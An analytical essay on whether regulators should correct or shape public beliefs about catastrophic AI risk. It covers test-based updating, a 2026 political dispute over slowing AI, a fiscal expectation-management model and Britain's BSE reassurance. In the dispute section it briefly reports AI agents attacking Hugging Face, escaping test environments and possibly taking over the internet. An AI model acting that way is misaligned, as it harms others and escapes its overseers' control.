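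Good news also reassures worried people slowly. Someone who gives the public's estimate a 90% chance of being right puts the risk at 9%, and one clean test lowers that only to 8.2%. Bringing it below 2%, the level at which release becomes worthwhile, would take six clean tests, different enough that an unsafe system that passed one wouldn't automatically pass the others.

Distrust can make even that impossible. Suppose this person thinks there is a 50% chance that the regulator would announce a clean result no matter what it found. However many clean results the regulator announces, the person's estimate will never fall below 8.2%, the level it would reach after a single clean test from a trusted source. The regulator can earn more trust by publishing bad results when it gets them, since an agency that only wanted to reassure people would hide them.

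A regulator that corrected the public's beliefs about AI's abilities might well make many people more afraid of catastrophe, because they seem to fear AI while expecting it to improve more slowly than specialists do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037.

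Even among AI experts, Field found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Learning about AI safety may have made the others more concerned, or people who were already concerned may have been more likely to learn about it. In the Harvard audience, people who knew more were no more worried before the talk than people who knew less, though almost everyone was already worried.

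Correcting a developer's beliefs may matter most, because its mistakes can harm everyone else. Suppose the developer gives the public's estimate only a 1% chance of being right, and so puts the risk at 0.2%. It then runs a test that catches half of dangerous systems but also wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the test raises an alarm, the developer's estimate should rise to 1%, which is still too low to justify the 0.3 safeguard. If a second, independent test of the same quality also raises an alarm, the estimate should rise to about 5%. A developer that counted the harm to everyone would then no longer want to release the system.

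## Shaping beliefs through official messages and policy

Shaping beliefs means changing them to produce an effect, such as calm voters or willing customers, whether or not they become more accurate. It differs from correcting beliefs when a message works too well. Suppose the regulator in the running example, who puts the risk at 1%, gives a speech that cuts the public's estimate from 10% to 0.1%. The regulator can stop there if the aim was to get the release accepted, since any estimate below 2% is low enough, but would have to give another speech if the aim was to correct the public, whose estimate is now too low by a factor of ten.

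### The dispute of September 2026

In July 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and several senior AI researchers signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It said society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (in Greek).

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. His post drew more than 125 million views. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

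Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down, because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer by helping to build its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. He proposed first putting outside evaluators inside every leading company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. *‘We must slow the pace’* (Financial Express, 2026) reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

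President Trump answered on 14 September by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and saying the same people had wrongly predicted that climate change would end the world. RedState's *Trump* (2026) prints these posts in full. In another post, which The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own* quotes, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

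Vice President JD Vance was milder, saying on the same day that the companies' pleas for regulation felt like "a bit of a trojan horse" (Rupar, 2026). He accepted that AI carried risks and wanted "smart" rules agreed between Congress and the White House, according to Mint's *JD Vance Calls AI Regulation Appeals A ‘Trojan Horse’*. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, saw an "orchestrated media campaign" to "alarm the public". On 16 September he suggested that Coxon's resignation was orchestrated too, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

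That same day, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, took the opposite position in her annual speech to the European Parliament. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) notes that she argued mainly from the danger of hacking, and treated agents' escapes from test environments as a sign of worse to come.

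By 29 September, Trump had moved some way himself. He and nearly two dozen technology executives signed an accord that endorsed outside audits. It has no legal force, though he called it "morally binding" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Earlier that day, he had promised to "never stifle" the technology (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). He also told government agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The new name gives no information about the danger, so it can't correct a belief, though it might make the technology sound more attractive or more alarming.

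### Do companies profit from fear?

Vance's suspicion makes economic sense. An audit that costs every company the same amount is harder on small companies and may ruin them, so an established company can gain from a rule that also burdens it. Townhall, a conservative site, accused Musk of wanting this. Amodei's second step would also have competitors agree to limit their progress. Competition law normally discourages such agreements, and Senator Ted Cruz opposed waiving antitrust rules to allow them. Fear can also be good advertising, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. According to Digi24, Max Junestrand, who runs the AI company Legora, attributed much of the talk about that summer's hacking incidents to marketing.

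Trump's version of the charge is weaker. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". But if the rules would bankrupt the companies, asking for them is a sign of sincerity. Trump and Vance can both be right only if the companies expect much weaker rules than the ones they ask for.

The companies reply that their warnings have hurt their own interests. Amodei writes that Anthropic kept arguing for regulation even when critics accused it of hype and regulatory capture, and that it is admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Researcher Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and needed six for his shares to vest, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. That is good evidence that he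 meant what he said, but weaker evidence that executives who kept their shares are sincere. Coxon said the executives sound calmer in public than in private, which outsiders can't check. He also said he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

A company can exploit a danger even when it is real. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future said nobody should trust "these self-interested billionaires" but everyone should take seriously the danger of what they are building, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. A regulator could sensibly discount the companies' advice about which rules to adopt while still examining their evidence of danger.

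Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, explained that by "hoax" Trump meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". This is at least a factual claim, but it doesn't contradict Hubinger, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at a little over 10% also expects people to survive. In his posts, Trump speculated about the motives of the people giving the warnings and offered no evidence about the risk. When Vance said Americans "shouldn't be scared of anything", he was telling them how to feel, and he could have said the same however high the risk was.

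Von der Leyen relied partly on what the companies had told her, and the companies might be wrong. She also had a reason to want public confidence, because she wanted more AI in factories, hospitals and farming. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) quotes her saying that Europe will never unlock AI's possibilities without addressing the risks. Taking people's fear seriously can be a good way to get them to use a product. She may have been both sincere and strategic, and a listener cannot tell the two apart.

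Townhall defended Trump with a line from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who told voters that a representative owes them his judgment and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. This is a serious argument in favor of a regulator keeping to its own 1% estimate. But Burke told voters openly that he might overrule them, rather than trying to change how they felt so that he wouldn't have to.

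Official stories may also limit the policies that people consider. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a manifesto that predicts extinction, one that celebrates faster technology and one about AI's present harms. It argues that such stories present the future as largely settled, which leaves little room for moderate regulation. If AI "will not be stopped", as Trump wrote, there is little point in discussing how fast it should go, though Trump still endorsed audits two weeks later. The paper covers only one text from each camp and doesn't measure any effect on policy.

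### Did the messages change anyone's mind?

The polls don't show whether the "hoax" posts changed public opinion. A Reuters/Ipsos survey that began three days after the posts still found a majority in favour of slowing AI down, but there is no earlier result for the same question to compare it with. Even an unchanged average could hide an effect, if Trump's voters became ten points less worried and an equal number of his opponents became ten points more worried.

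There was some sign of a partisan split. According to Digi24, people who voted for Trump in 2024 were almost evenly divided between pausing AI development (44%) and continuing it (40%). They were also more likely than Kamala Harris's voters to call the warnings a marketing stunt. But Trump's voters may have held these views before he posted anything.

A better test would show the posts to a random half of a sample, show the other half something unrelated, and question everyone again a month later. The president may have been responding to the polls more than shaping them. Eastland links the president's change of tone to the coming elections and to a Quinnipiac poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails.

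### Managing pessimism through taxes

A government can also change what people expect without saying anything. *Managing pessimistic expectations and fiscal policy* (Karantounias, 2013) models a government that faces unpredictable spending, such as the cost of a war. The government pays by taxing wages, which discourages work, and by selling bonds whose payout depends on what happens. It fully trusts its own probabilities and uses them to judge people's welfare.

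Households have the multiplier preferences described earlier, with the government's probabilities as their best guess. The worse an outcome would be for them, the more they overweight it, and taxes partly determine how bad each outcome is.

For example, suppose the government thinks war and peace are equally likely next year. War would lower households' utility by 0.4, and their trust in the probabilities, θ, is 1. Households then act as if the odds of war were e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as high, which puts the chance of war at 60%. If we ignore interest and assume a dollar is worth the same in war and peace, they will pay $60 for a bond that pays $100 only in war and $40 for one that pays $100 only in peace. The government thinks each is worth $50.

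This gives the government a reason to tax heavily in wartime. It can raise $60 today by promising to pay out $100 from wartime taxes, although it thinks there is only an even chance that it will have to collect those taxes and discourage work.

The government also has a reason to do the opposite. Governments have money to spare in peacetime, so they mostly want to sell bonds that pay out then, and those bonds are worth more if households think peace is likely. Suppose the government raises peacetime taxes and cuts wartime taxes until war would leave households worse off by only 0.2. Households then act as if the chance of war were 55%, and the peacetime bond sells for $45. Karantounias calls this expectation management. He finds that the two motives typically conflict, and that together they make tax rates persist from one year to the next.

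If people's pessimism about AI comes from ambiguity aversion, a regulator can reduce it by making a disaster less harmful. The ambiguity-averse person with a θ of 20, who treats a 1% risk as if it were 11%, values release with the 0.3 safeguard at −0.39. Suppose another measure, such as backup power and food supplies, cost the same but halved the harm instead of the probability. The person would then act as if the risk were 3.4% and value release at 0.21. Someone who simply calculates expected values would rate the two measures equally.

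This wouldn't work on a person who believes the risk is 10% because Hubinger said so. That person would value release at −1.8 with either measure. It wouldn't work for extinction either, since nobody knows how to halve that harm.

Other parts of the model don't fit AI. The government in the model profits from selling bonds, but an AI regulator would gain from a calmer public only indirectly, for example through greater use of AI products. The model also assumes the government can be confident in its own probabilities, and in AI regulation that confidence is what people dispute.

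The households also already know the government's probabilities, so they learn nothing new about the danger from its policies. In reality, a rule can reveal what the regulator thinks. Someone who trusts the regulator and sees it require the 0.3 safeguard might reasonably conclude that it puts the risk above 1.2%. A safeguard meant to calm people could frighten those who trust the regulator most, unless the regulator explains why it acted. Trump's accord could have had the same effect on people who had believed him about the hoax.

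### Forecasts that change the danger

In Karantounias's model, households' beliefs don't affect the chance of war, but public beliefs might affect the chance of an AI catastrophe, because frightened voters can demand precautions that reassured voters would not.

In one version of the running example, the true risk is 3% if nobody takes precautions. Developers can add safeguards that cost 0.1 each, and each one halves the remaining risk. A safeguard is then worth adding as long as the remaining risk seems to be above 0.4%. The table shows what happens when different estimates of the original risk guide policy.

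| Estimate that guides policy | Safeguards added | Actual risk afterwards | Actual value of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (public) | 5 | 0.09% | 0.45 |
| 3% (correct) | 3 | 0.38% | 0.51 |
| 1% (regulator) | 2 | 0.75% | 0.43 |
| 0.1% (developer) | 0 | 3% | −0.5 |

Policy based on the public's estimate of 10% reduces the actual risk to about 0.1%, the level the developer claimed. Policy based on the developer's estimate leaves the risk at 30 times that level. Compared with using the correct estimate, using the public's wastes 0.06, the regulator's about 0.09 and the developer's 1.01.

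The pessimists would probably look foolish afterwards. With five safeguards, 20 releases in a row have a 98% chance of all going safely, and a politician could cite that record as proof that the fear was a hoax. If voters agreed and scrapped the safeguards, the risk would return to 3% per release. The next 20 releases would still have a 54% chance of all going safely, so the mistake might go unnoticed for some time.

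RedState supports Trump by arguing that doomsayers are generally wrong. But by this reasoning, every disaster people prevented counts as a false alarm. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some countries that did much less also had few problems, so part of the money was probably wasted, but nobody can say exactly how much.

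Forecasters could avoid some of this confusion by publishing two estimates, one of the risk without new precautions and one of the risk with them. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience only for the first, the risk if companies carry on largely unimpeded. Readers can infer little from such an estimate about the risk if governments intervene.

Fear of catastrophic AI risk can make developers race to build AI before a rival they trust even less, as in Tan's model, or discourage people from investing in a future they don't expect to see. A regulator that exaggerated the danger to get more safeguards might speed up the race instead.

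### What reassurance cost in Britain

In 1986, British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease of cattle. A government working party concluded in 1989 that it was most unlikely to affect people, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers and officials tended to repeat the conclusion without the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger for television cameras, and the chief medical officer said that everyone could eat British beef safely.

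On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably spread to people, as a new form of the brain disease CJD. Within days the European Union banned exports of British beef.

A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, found in 2000 that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed the risk was remote. But they had been so anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction that they played down the uncertainty, and the inquiry concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake". People felt betrayed in 1996, and the government lost credibility on other risks too.

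The reassurance also weakened the precautions. From 1989, slaughterhouses had to remove the parts of a carcass most likely to carry the disease, including the brain and spinal cord. The inquiry found that the government hadn't properly explained the possible danger to the people who carried out and enforced this rule. In 1995, inspectors were still finding carcasses with pieces of spinal cord attached.

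The new disease has killed 178 people in Britain, far fewer than some scientists feared in the 1990s. An official who had called the risk small but uncertain, and said what was being done about it, would have little to apologise for. But nobody can know how shoppers would have reacted to that message in 1990. It might have ruined many farmers over a danger that seemed remote at the time.

Suppose a soothing message in the running example would bring back use of the system worth 0.05. If people later discovered that the regulator had hidden its doubts, they would reject its assurances about another system, preventing a release worth 0.5. The message is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. The Phillips Inquiry had access to the government's internal papers, and AI companies have employees like Coxon, so a regulator shouldn't count on keeping its doubts private. If the doubts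 came out, people might also ignore the regulator's later warnings.

### Is it wrong to manage beliefs?

Voters use their beliefs about a danger to decide whether the government is handling it well. If the government adjusts those beliefs to suit its policy, it partly controls how voters judge it. This is a problem even when the policy is good and the officials mean well.

The standard defence is that officials influence beliefs whatever they do. The regulator could present its 1% as "1 in 100", "99% safe" or "a real chance that everyone dies", and each would leave a different impression, as would refusing to give a number. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein make a similar point about choices in *Nudge* (2008), where a cafeteria has to put some food first and whatever it puts first will sell better.

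Official messages can't avoid influencing people, but that doesn't justify every kind of influence. A doctor can't describe an operation without influencing the patient, yet we can still distinguish a doctor who looks for the clearest words from one who looks for the words most likely to get the patient to sign the consent form. *Nudge* itself accepts the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a government shouldn't adopt a policy it would be unwilling to defend in public.

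This test rules out many attempts to shape beliefs through official messages. A regulator can admit that it compared a risk with road deaths because most people find small percentages hard to picture, and the comparison will still work. But if it admitted that it called the risk tiny so that people would keep using the product, the message would stop working. The test doesn't catch honest mistakes. If Trump really believes that the danger is a hoax, he can publicly defend saying so, and listeners still need to ask for his evidence.

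Shaping public beliefs is easiest to defend when a belief can make itself true. If depositors think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, so a finance minister who calls the bank safe may make it safe. But trusting a dangerous AI model doesn't make it less dangerous. Reassurance might still reduce the risk indirectly in some cases, for example if calming two rival developers would slow their race.

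A regulator that can't show that its estimate is right has another reason not to try to change other people's beliefs. In the example where the risk was 3%, the regulator estimated 1%, and the best policy was three safeguards. If the regulator had persuaded everyone to accept its estimate, nobody would have argued for the third safeguard.
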